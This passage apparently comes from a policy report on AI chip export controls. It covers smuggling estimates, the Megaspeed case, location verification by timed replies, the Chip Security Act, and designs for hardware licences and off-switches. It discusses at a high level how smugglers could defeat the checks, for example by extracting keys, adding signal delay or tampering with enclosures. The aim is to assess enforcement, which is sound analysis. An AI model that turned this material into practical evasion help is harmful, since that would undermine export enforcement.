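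| Xbox One (2013) | The same | Over ten years for a partial break, over twelve for a full one | No, the full break needs work on each console and affects only the 2013 model | The partial break, yes; the full one, no |
| Nvidia's mining limit (2021) | Full-speed Ethereum mining | Under three weeks by Nvidia's mistake, about fourteen months for a nearly complete bypass by outsiders | Yes, for most models, through software | Partly, with a revised limit on later cards |

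Flaws in permanent startup code last the longest. Manufacturers make this code unchangeable so that attackers cannot replace it, but that also prevents them from correcting their own mistakes. Nintendo had already sold millions of Switch consoles with such a flaw when researchers disclosed it, and it could fix only consoles it had not yet made.

### The breaks that nobody counts

These cases are a biased sample because they are famous. Hackers choose products that many people own or that promise money or prestige, and journalists rarely write about a lock that nobody has tried to open. Many obscure locks on industrial machines may have worked for decades. The table therefore does not show how often hardware locks fail in general.

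Bad design also explains some of these failures. Harrison and colleagues reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and concluded that proper design and careful implementation could prevent most of them. They complain that researchers keep citing the same few incidents, including modified game consoles, without asking what went wrong.

Secret breaks bias the record the other way, by making locks look stronger than they are. After the DVD lock failed, film and electronics companies built a new one for high-definition discs, called AACS, which let them block the keys of compromised players on future discs. Blocking the leaked keys protected new discs only briefly. According to the blog Freedom to Tinker, SlySoft, a company that sold copying software, had already extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until the known keys stopped working. Anyone judging AACS by its public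 breaks would have thought it had recovered.

The Xbox One may also have been broken in secret. In 3mdeb's account of the 2019 talk, Chen described a group that had bought several consoles, stripped a chip layer by layer and defeated its protections. The account is short and may be garbled, since Chen also said that nobody had cracked the console to enable piracy or cheating. Both statements could be true if the group did the work for research and never released a usable bypass. In early 2022, the criminal group Lapsus$ threatened to publish a bypass of Nvidia's mining limit but never did, and it is unclear whether the group had one.

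Each time in the table is therefore the longest the lock can have lasted before someone got past it. The people behind the known breaks mostly wanted recognition or customers, so they had to publish, while a smuggler of AI chips would not have to.

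## Checking where exported AI chips are

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Successful smuggling usually stays hidden, so any estimate of its scale has to start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists happen to find. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives one estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025 alone, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

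Location verification is the remedy closest to becoming law. It would help the US government find out where exported chips are, but it would not stop a chip from working, wherever it was.

### Counting what nobody declares

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a similar number, 466,000 chips over the same two years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, used evidence from both exports and sales in China. For exports, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to about 157,000 chips. It lowered this total to allow for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. For sales in China, where selling the chips is not illegal and sellers look openly for customers, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year.

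Because some smuggled chips are much faster than others, Epoch AI also converted its results to the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. The median estimate was about 530,000 from the export side and about 700,000 from the Chinese side. The combined estimate was 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total computing power for AI, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

That range is wide mostly because no one knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It considered rates from 10% to 80% and wrote that the evidence does not allow a confident choice. Two cases also account for more than four-fifths of the alleged chips, and it is unclear how many chips reached China in either case. In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth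 of Nvidia chips, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China.

Averaging the two estimates also makes the combined range narrower than either original range. The narrower range is justified only if the two estimates are wrong for different reasons.

Two earlier estimates were similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the two-year total at about 378,000. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the think tank's method for the Chinese side.

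The research organisation C4ADS looked for individual transactions instead. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese procurement records to find 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought in about six months, bundled into larger contracts with obscure suppliers. In trade records, Kondi found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The third route was Megaspeed, a company with opaque owners. The shipments are better documented than most smuggling stories, but they are worth well under 1% of the value of the two largest alleged cases. Kondi thinks they almost certainly understate the trade, which is surely right, but there is no way to tell from them by how much.

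National trade statistics are even harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Some of those machines may have been on their way to China. But Malaysia may also have been building its own data centres, and buyers were hurrying to get ahead of a new US export rule. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

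### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company based in Singapore. Kondi, citing Bloomberg and *The New York Times*, describes it as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. By late 2025, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The 50,000 missing chips are the second-largest entry in Epoch AI's list. They might be in storage or at another site, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

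Megaspeed's origins also drew suspicion. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department blocked sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that a new Singaporean entity took ownership of Megaspeed three weeks later, and that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days after that. It had no customers or experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then obtained a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, borrowed billions and spent them on AI chips. Sellers did not need a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

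Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he had not been aware of any diversion by Megaspeed at the time. Senators pressed him on how many chips Megaspeed had received, and McGuire called his answers evasive.

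Checking where Megaspeed's chips are would help with only one of the two suspicions about the company. If 50,000 chips had moved from Malaysia to China, they would have failed a location check unless someone had defeated it. But if the company was a front for Chinese owners, its chips could stay in the declared building and pass every check. Tech Policy Press published this objection in May 2025, soon after lawmakers proposed tracking. It argued that a chip in Singapore might be serving a US company's regional customers or an intermediary with ties to China, and that its location would be the same in both cases.

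The export rules of 16 November 2026 cover some cases that location checks would miss. They require a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, so a company like Megaspeed could no longer buy chips without one.

Before an export, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can examine a buyer's paperwork. Afterward, it relies on trade records, intelligence, tips, companies that report their own violations, and visits to some of the sites. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. According to Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), most of the chips are made outside the United States and may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before anyone switches them on. The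 chips can be diverted at each sale.

### Timing a reply

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends locating chips by measuring delay rather than by GPS. According to the paper, GPS receivers may not get a clear satellite signal inside a data centre, and someone can feed them false signals with about $200 worth of equipment. Methods that work out a position from nearby Wi-Fi routers or phone masts depend on public equipment that is also easy to manipulate. Measuring delay is far less precise, with results anywhere from about 10 to 1,000 km, but the results are harder to fake.

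Suppose a trusted server in Singapore is checking a particular chip. The server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature. The server verifies the signature, which nobody could have prepared in advance because the number was new. The server also measures how long the exchange took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of delay. If the reply arrives after 4 ms, the chip is within 400 km. A chip 2,600 km away, roughly the distance from Singapore to Hong Kong, would need at least 26 ms to reply, even if it signed instantly and the cable ran straight.

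The area within 400 km of Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. The 4 ms reply therefore shows that the chip isn't in China, but not which country it is in. IAPS treats locating a chip and ruling out a country as separate problems. Finding a chip that could be anywhere takes a large network of servers and raises unsettled engineering questions. Showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country is easier, and IAPS thought that software alone could do it for less than $1 million, including several years of maintenance.

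Checking a chip's location is harder near a border. To confirm that a chip 150 km from China is outside the country, the server would have to receive its reply within 1.5 ms, including the time the chip takes to produce its signature. The server would therefore need to be very close to the chip.

A verifier can trust a fast reply much more than a slow one. Congestion or an indirect cable route can delay the signal, and the chip's owner can delay it deliberately to make a chip next door to the server look as if it were on another continent. The owner cannot make a distant chip look close in the same way, because nothing can speed the signal up beyond its physical limit. If a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur takes 30 ms to answer, it may have been smuggled to Hong Kong or may just have a poor connection, and someone has to investigate.

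The distance inferred from a fast reply depends on assumptions about the connection. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so if an adversary has a private radio link, a 4 ms reply would guarantee only that the chip was within 600 km. IAPS raises a related problem with dark fibre, which is cable not in ordinary use. Some schemes estimate distance from typical internet speeds, which are well below the physical limit, so a chip replying over a private cable could seem closer than it is. A scheme that uses only the physical limit avoids this mistake, but its circles are larger.

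A more serious weakness, described by O'Gara and colleagues, is that the server locates the private key rather than the chip. An owner might extract the key and leave it in Singapore while the chip is used in China. To address this, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying a chip by the characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. The method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but these don't show how well it would work with hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, or against someone trying to imitate a fingerprint.

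If each chip has its own key, extracting keys is still much less convenient for smugglers than copying Apple's shared key was for Hackintosh users, because a smuggler has to succeed again with every chip. If each attempt had a 99% chance of success and the attempts were independent, a smuggler with 500 chips would have less than a 1% chance of hiding them all. That chance could be much higher if one software flaw exposed the keys of every chip of the same model, because the attempts would no longer be independent. And one unresponsive chip among 500 might look like an ordinary breakdown.

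### What CSET concluded

The most thorough comparison of methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, which Feldgoise discussed with Tavenner in October 2026. CSET assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The methods were physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes GPS, network-based methods and the timing of replies (which CSET calls ping-based location verification). Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or impossible to verify.

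CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two remaining methods, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of them. This result does not depend on a particular guess about costs or the amount of smuggling. But the simulation covers only the possibilities its designers included, and nobody has yet been able to observe how often smugglers would fool the timing check. If smugglers often succeeded, inspections would look better, because inspections do not depend on a key.

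Feldgoise said the timing method has serious limitations. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The method also does not reveal who is using a chip, so it cannot detect when someone in China rents one abroad. Voltgrid News adds that adversaries with enough resources could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

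CSET therefore wants inspections as well, particularly to follow up suspicious results. Inspectors can check things that a timed reply can't show, such as whether the racks contain the chips listed in the records, but they only see what is there on the day of the visit. Epoch AI's list includes a smuggling broker, known as William, who was arranging an order so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. Epoch AI still counts 2,400 chips under William's name.

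### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that a bipartisan group of eight representatives introduced a House version on 15 May. The bill covers high-performance AI chips already subject to US export controls.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). This is looser than the common description of it as a bill to put trackers in chips. Commerce would choose the mechanism, and both timed replies and periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip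 Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists attestations by companies as another option. Here an attestation is a company's statement about its chips, not a signed message from the chip itself. If Commerce accepted such statements, the law would add little to the paperwork that Megaspeed's suppliers already had.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the definition doesn't require the audits to be random or unannounced. A company could therefore move anything it wanted to hide before the inspectors came.

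The duty to report may matter more than the choice of mechanism. Commerce would have to write a rule requiring reports to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. Evidence of tampering would also have to go to BIS. A smuggler can easily keep a chip offline so that it never responds to a challenge, but under such a rule the failure to respond would eventually have to be reported. The rule would also create a good deal of work for BIS, because chips stop responding for innocent reasons too.

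The deadlines are long. Commerce would have a year from enactment to impose the basic requirement, compared with 180 days in the 2025 version. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, written for IAPS, also uses a horizon of about a year for methods the government could introduce soon. Commerce would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and, if it decided to require them, up to two more years to do so. If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks might not start until December 2027 and stronger ones until the end of 2030. The rules probably wouldn't cover a chip exported before they took effect unless its owner re-exported or transferred it.

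The basic mechanism required by the bill only has to make it possible to verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The bill does not require a kill switch, so a smuggled chip could keep working at full speed.

As of early December 2026 the act is not yet law but probably soon will be. In November it was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills, and Faisal described him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. A few days later Senator Jim Banks named Cotton among the senators with export-control legislation "baked into" the defence bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The final wording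 could still differ from the March version, particularly on the timetable and the choice of mechanisms, which are the sort of detail that negotiators change.

### Industry's objections and Nvidia's change of course

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Technology and semiconductor trade associations also argued that the methods needed years of further review and that companies should first validate them "at a global deployment scale". CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, answered that nobody could validate the technology at that scale without deploying it. It also pointed out that prototypes already ran on Nvidia's H100 chips.

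By then Nvidia had built something similar. In December 2025 it announced a software service for data-centre operators, later called Fleet Intelligence. PC Gamer, citing Reuters' sources, reported that the software estimates a chip's approximate location using the chip's confidential-computing features and the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it. PC Guide quoted Nvidia as saying that its chips contained no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

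Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, co-sponsored the act. In an interview on 12 November 2026, he told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster's remark would not settle much by itself, because he wants the bill to pass and nobody else has publicly described the conversations.

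Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that customers could use it to prove the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's reporters saw the accompanying changes as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The timing also suited Nvidia, because Huang was about to appear before Congress.

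After this, "potentially infeasible" is hard to defend, at least for newer chips. The bill would require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate", which gives Commerce some room if a method fails. "Untested" is still partly fair, because the operators who installed Fleet Intelligence when it was optional presumably had nothing to hide. Their experience shows that the software runs on a large number of chips, but not whether it would work against a smuggler who tampers with the hardware.

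Nvidia's promise also has gaps. Voltgrid News noted that the company gave no starting date, no list of chip models and no consequence for operators that refuse. The tool depends on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two latest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Epoch AI estimates that more than four-fifths of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s and H200s, which are from an earlier generation. Also, 100,000 chips is less than a quarter of the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved into China in two years.

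It is also unclear how Nvidia would bind a company that it doesn't sell to. Megaspeed went on receiving chips through other customers after Nvidia stopped selling to it. A legal duty on exporters would reach further down the supply chain than a condition in Nvidia's own contracts, which is one reason the act matters even if Nvidia keeps its promise. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* discusses whether controls built into chips can make up for weak institutions. Location checks fairly clearly can't, because they only produce a list of chips that somebody ought to investigate.

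### After the alarm

A chip that fails a location check can still train models. If it is already in a Chinese data centre, US officials can't send an inspector to collect it. They can trace the company that bought it, prosecute anyone within reach and stop further sales, so the checks help mainly by preventing later shipments. That benefit might have been large in the case of Megaspeed, which received chips for about two years before it went on Nvidia's list. If the first few thousand chips had been diverted, their unexplained failure to respond to location checks could have raised suspicion much sooner.

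A location check doesn't have to be perfect to help enforcement. Feldgoise told Tavenner that preventing all smuggling would be impossible and that the aim is to find and disrupt the large rings. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* similarly argues that knowing where chips are would let BIS focus its limited resources on suspicious activity. Having to spend money to defeat the check might also deter some smugglers, though Feldgoise considers the size of that effect unknowable. IAPS thought that combining timed replies with a central register of chips would probably make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state adversaries.

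China's government has little to fear from a US list of missing chips, and the intermediaries who supply Chinese companies can dissolve one firm and register another. Detection therefore works against them only if it is quick enough to interrupt the supply.

In May 2025 Reuters reported that Foster's planned bill would direct regulators to write rules on tracking chips and on preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act kept the tracking but not the startup restriction.

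## Making AI chips refuse unauthorised use

A location check leaves a smuggled chip running at full speed, whereas an operating licence would slow or stop it once the chip's signed permission expired. O'Gara and colleagues point to a similar scheme already on the market, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy a licence to unlock certain functions of an Intel chip. An operating licence would also cover the chip's ordinary work, and owners may try much harder to avoid it.

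### The licence as an algorithm

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version simple enough to add to existing chips through a firmware update. The licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and states how many clock cycles (the basic ticks of a processor) the chip may run. An authority, such as an export regulator, signs the file with its private key. The chip holds the matching public key and follows these steps:

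1. When it starts, or when its allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance makes sense, and that the authority's signature is genuine.
3. If no licence passes, it reports an error and does no work until it receives one that does.
4. If a licence passes, it permanently records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally.
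5. It reduces the meter as it works. At zero, it goes back to step 1.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use up in 500,000 seconds, or a little under six days. If the authority stopped issuing licences, a chip that had just loaded its last one would stop within a week. A 30-day licence would need about 5.2 × 10¹⁵ cycles, and the authority might have to wait a month for the chip to stop.

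Short licences give faster control but mean more work for everyone. They also take up more memory, because the chip has to record each licence it has used. Over five years of constant use, a chip would use about 315 six-day licences. Petrie thinks the suitable memory on existing chips may only have room to record tens or hundreds, so six days could be too short for some chips.

Another drawback of counting cycles is that an unused licence stays valid indefinitely. The authority can add an expiry date, but the chip then needs a clock that its owner cannot reset. The authority can also ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more.

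An unlicensed chip could slow down instead of stopping completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty proposed controls, describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance, so ten thousand of them would do the work of a hundred licensed chips.

The owner of a chip controls what reaches the chip, and so could block an order from the authority to stop running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. Such a licence also works without an internet connection, since someone can carry it to the chip on a drive.

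The hardware checks for an operating licence, but the chip could do arithmetic without one, so the scheme works only if the check stays in place. This requires the authority to keep its signing key secret and the manufacturer to protect its firmware-signing key. The chip needs an accurate meter or clock, an unchangeable identity and a reliable record of the licences it has used. It must reject firmware that is outdated or that the manufacturer did not sign. The casing must stop the owner from physically tampering with the chip.

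In one respect, chip designers have an easier job than Apple had. Every Intel Mac contained the secret key to macOS, whereas a chip that verifies licences needs only a public key, which can't be used to create new licences.

### Three places to put the check

Firmware licences would use security features that some chips already have. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 verifies the signature on its firmware and rejects old versions. Petrie thought licensing would probably be simpler to add than Nvidia's mining limit, because the chip would not have to detect what its owner was calculating. But only the manufacturer can sign the firmware, so licensing would require its cooperation, whether voluntary or forced.

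The owners of chips already in use would also have to install the update. Petrie suggests making warranties or future purchases depend on it, with an attestation from each chip to prove it is installed. That might persuade a cloud company that buys new chips every year, but a smuggler has no warranty to lose.

Petrie concedes that firmware licences on unmodified hardware would be vulnerable to physical attacks, though these might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider firmware licences on current chips "very unlikely to be secure against state actors".

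*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design that builds thousands of copies of the check into the circuits of new chips. Each copy is a small circuit, called a security block, with its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the power comes on. The block produces a random number, the authority signs a licence for that number, and the block increases its allowance. Each block also does a small job that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. When a block's allowance runs out, it stops doing that job and the chip's results are no longer correct.

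An attacker would have to get past most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the useful circuits next to them, whereas most locks can be defeated through a single weakness. The design tries to give a check some of the strength of a hardware dependence by making the circuits that enforce the licence hard to separate from the circuits that do the chip's useful work.

The blocks would take up little room. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 leaves little margin for properly protecting each block against physical tampering, judging by how much space such protection takes up in smartcards and payment terminals. Each round of licensing would send about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which may worry operators who keep their data centres offline to prevent data from getting out.

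Petrie mainly aimed to stop a secret, non-governmental, billion-dollar project from using 10,000 or more chips without permission. Resisting a state that openly attacks chips in its possession is a more ambitious goal.

The third design, FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), adds a separate guarantee processor between the AI chip and the outside world and seals both inside an enclosure. It leaves the chip's own circuits largely unchanged. If sensors detect tampering, the enclosure erases the secret keys inside and can be set to disable the chip permanently.

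All data going in and out passes through the guarantee processor, so it could apply more detailed rules than allowing or blocking all use. Petrie and colleagues suggest, for example, that small jobs might run freely while very large training runs need a licence. Signed updates could later change the rules, and owners might have to install one every three months to keep their chips working. But the processor can check only the computation. If someone uses a model to look for weaknesses in a computer system, the processor cannot detect whether that person wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

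The enclosure is the hardest part. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, found only four products on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for security hardware. Those products protect specialised cryptographic processors. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape without leaving openings for tools. Repairs are also difficult because opening the enclosure should count as an attack. One suggestion is to seal in spare chips from the start. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably break into even the best of today's enclosures, though they could not estimate the cost per device.

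### How close they are to use

The table compares the three designs. The time estimates for firmware and FlexHEG come from Scher and Thiergart, and the estimate for circuits in new chips comes from Petrie and Aarne. The ratings are Ansari's, from April 2026.

| | Licences in existing firmware | Security circuits in new chips | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on chips already sold? | Yes, if the owner installs the update | No | Possibly, with an added or replaced part |
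| Estimated time | 1–3 years to design and introduce | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips | 2–5 years to design and introduce |
| Readiness in April 2026 | Near-term if built on existing commercial security features; research needed to resist states | Research needed | Research needed |
| Prospects against a state | Very poor | Unknown | Poor with today's enclosures |

Scher and Thiergart assumed a political effort on the scale of the US response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, and had low confidence in most of their numbers. Without such an effort, their estimates are probably closer to minimums.

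Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security circuits to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips were no longer useful for the most advanced AI work. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the process would end between the middle of 2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if the world's stock of AI chips grew more slowly than it has been, because older chips would then matter for longer. Ansari cites a similar estimate of five and a half to eight years, but Aarne contributed to both estimates, so their agreement adds little evidence.

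In April 2024 Petrie thought that firmware licences could be in use within 12 months, with a proof of concept after three. Two years later Ansari still listed licences enforced by hardware under "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Lack of demand may explain this better than technical difficulty, since a manufacturer has little reason to develop a feature that its customers do not want and no law requires. The closest thing to a legal mandate is the Chip Security Act, and according to CSIS its 2025 version left the question of throttling (slowing chips down) to a later feasibility study.

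FlexHEG is also behind schedule. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. Ansari placed it in the same category as the licences, so it seems very unlikely to be ready by 2027 for anything beyond a trial. A replacement network card, which connects a server's chips to the rest of a data centre, might be quicker, because some operators already fit their own.

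Petrie wrote or co-wrote all three designs, which makes the independent ratings more valuable. But the raters assessed the published proposals and did not attack any hardware. Until someone builds these devices and skilled people try to break them, nobody can say how much any of them would cost to defeat.

### Settling for detection

Several of these researchers do not expect a chip to withstand a state's attacks on its own. They would combine a modest lock with measures that reveal interference, including tamper-evident seals, cameras and inspections. Scher and Thiergart, for instance, suggest backing up firmware licences with security cameras. They rate tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, and chips that disable themselves when attacked as only moderately feasible.

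Ansari makes the fullest case for this approach and divides attackers into three groups. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting will mostly look for weaknesses in software, and existing techniques can deal with many of those. Well-funded groups outside government may attack some chips physically. Against both groups, the lock only has to make evasion more expensive than compliance. States can take individual chips apart in specialised laboratories, but would find it very hard to do this to thousands. Against states, Ansari would settle for ensuring that an attack leaves evidence. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which cannot physically stop a country from misusing its nuclear material but has a good chance of noticing.

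Petrie and Aarne would use some of the same equipment, such as seals and cameras that run day and night. Data centres usually have cameras already. Some Cold War seals reportedly proved breakable, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could interfere with a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed. Technicians have to open the equipment for routine maintenance, so inspectors would need a way to tell repairs from tampering.

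Because AI development requires large numbers of chips, inspectors who examine a random sample have a good chance of exposing the large-scale cheating that matters for training advanced models. They are unlikely to catch someone who needs only a few chips. Suppose an owner has tampered with 500 of 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 60 at random. If tampering always leaves a visible mark, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If they recognise the marks only half the time, the chance is still about 78%. With only ten altered chips, it drops to about 6% even if the marks are always visible.

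Inspection is also the only one of these measures that Ansari considers ready now, although it is labour-intensive.

A regulator can use licences to act on what inspectors find. Petrie points out that if inspectors found chips missing, the regulator could stop renewing those chips' licences. Petrie and Aarne also suggest making renewal depend on auditors having seen evidence of proper use. The lock then has to last only until the next renewal is due, and the owner has a reason to let the inspectors in.

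But all this works only if the chips' owner lets inspectors in. A cloud company in Malaysia that wants more chips might agree, and so might a government that has signed a treaty and expects the same access in return. Firmware licences look weakest for smuggled chips already in China, where they would have to work without inspections, seals or cameras, possibly against an owner with a state's help.

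### The dispute over off-switches

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator told the company to explain itself and supply proof, and that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips. About two weeks earlier, the US government had let Nvidia resume selling the H20 in China. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely, in a statement quoted in CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

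Within a week the company published a longer reply, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies its writer as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official. Reber was answering Washington as well as Beijing. He wrote that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches and that no law should require them, because a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's chips run medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as AI models, so an attack using the switch could do widespread damage. Reber compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

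A backdoor is a hidden way in, whereas a kill switch could be part of a completely public licensing scheme, though Reber treats the two as much the same thing. CAIS Action Fund relies on this distinction when it defends location checks, arguing that the software would be transparent and under the owner's control. That defence would not work for operating licences, which would be pointless if the owner could switch them off, and the group does not use it for them. It says instead that the Chip Security Act prohibits vulnerabilities such as kill switches, which is a stronger claim than the passage it quotes supports. On off-switches, then, a leading supporter of the bill is closer to Nvidia than it appears from the public argument.

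The single point of failure that Reber raises is a serious problem for licences, because an unlicensed chip is off by default. If the authority lost its signing keys, or its service failed for longer than a licence lasts, large numbers of lawful chips would begin to stop working. A design fault in the security blocks could also stop every chip of one model, and the manufacturer could not repair the circuits after the sale. If someone stole the keys, smuggled chips could run indefinitely.

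Petrie proposes ways to deal with most of these problems. The authority could keep backup keys in several places, require several independent parties to sign, and use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one accident would not affect them all. Licences that last for days would leave time to restore a broken connection or deliver new licences by hand. Ordinary chip testing should catch most faults in the blocks. These measures would make a mass shutdown less likely, but each backup key must also be guarded, and longer licences weaken the authority's control.

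Nvidia's chips already depend on one secret key, which signs their firmware, and a thief who had it could do a lot of harm. But the owner of a working chip can decline a firmware update, and would have to renew a licence to keep using the chip. Reber's objection is therefore stronger against compulsory renewal than against the security features Nvidia already sells.

FlexHEG's designers also offer owners some protection against the authority. The enclosure's self-destruct mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Petrie and colleagues also propose a "bill of rights", a basic set of uses that would remain available without a licence, such as running small clusters. This guarantee would protect owners only if the authority could not revoke it, but then the authority could not reliably correct a loophole in it either.

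Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted from 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys, and researchers found flaws in it. CSIS draws the same parallel and adds that European and Asian companies sold alternatives by advertising their privacy. The comparison is loose technically, because Clipper put the contents of messages at risk, while a licence can work without revealing what a chip is calculating. It is better commercially, since in both cases foreign buyers would have to trust a mechanism that another government had asked for.

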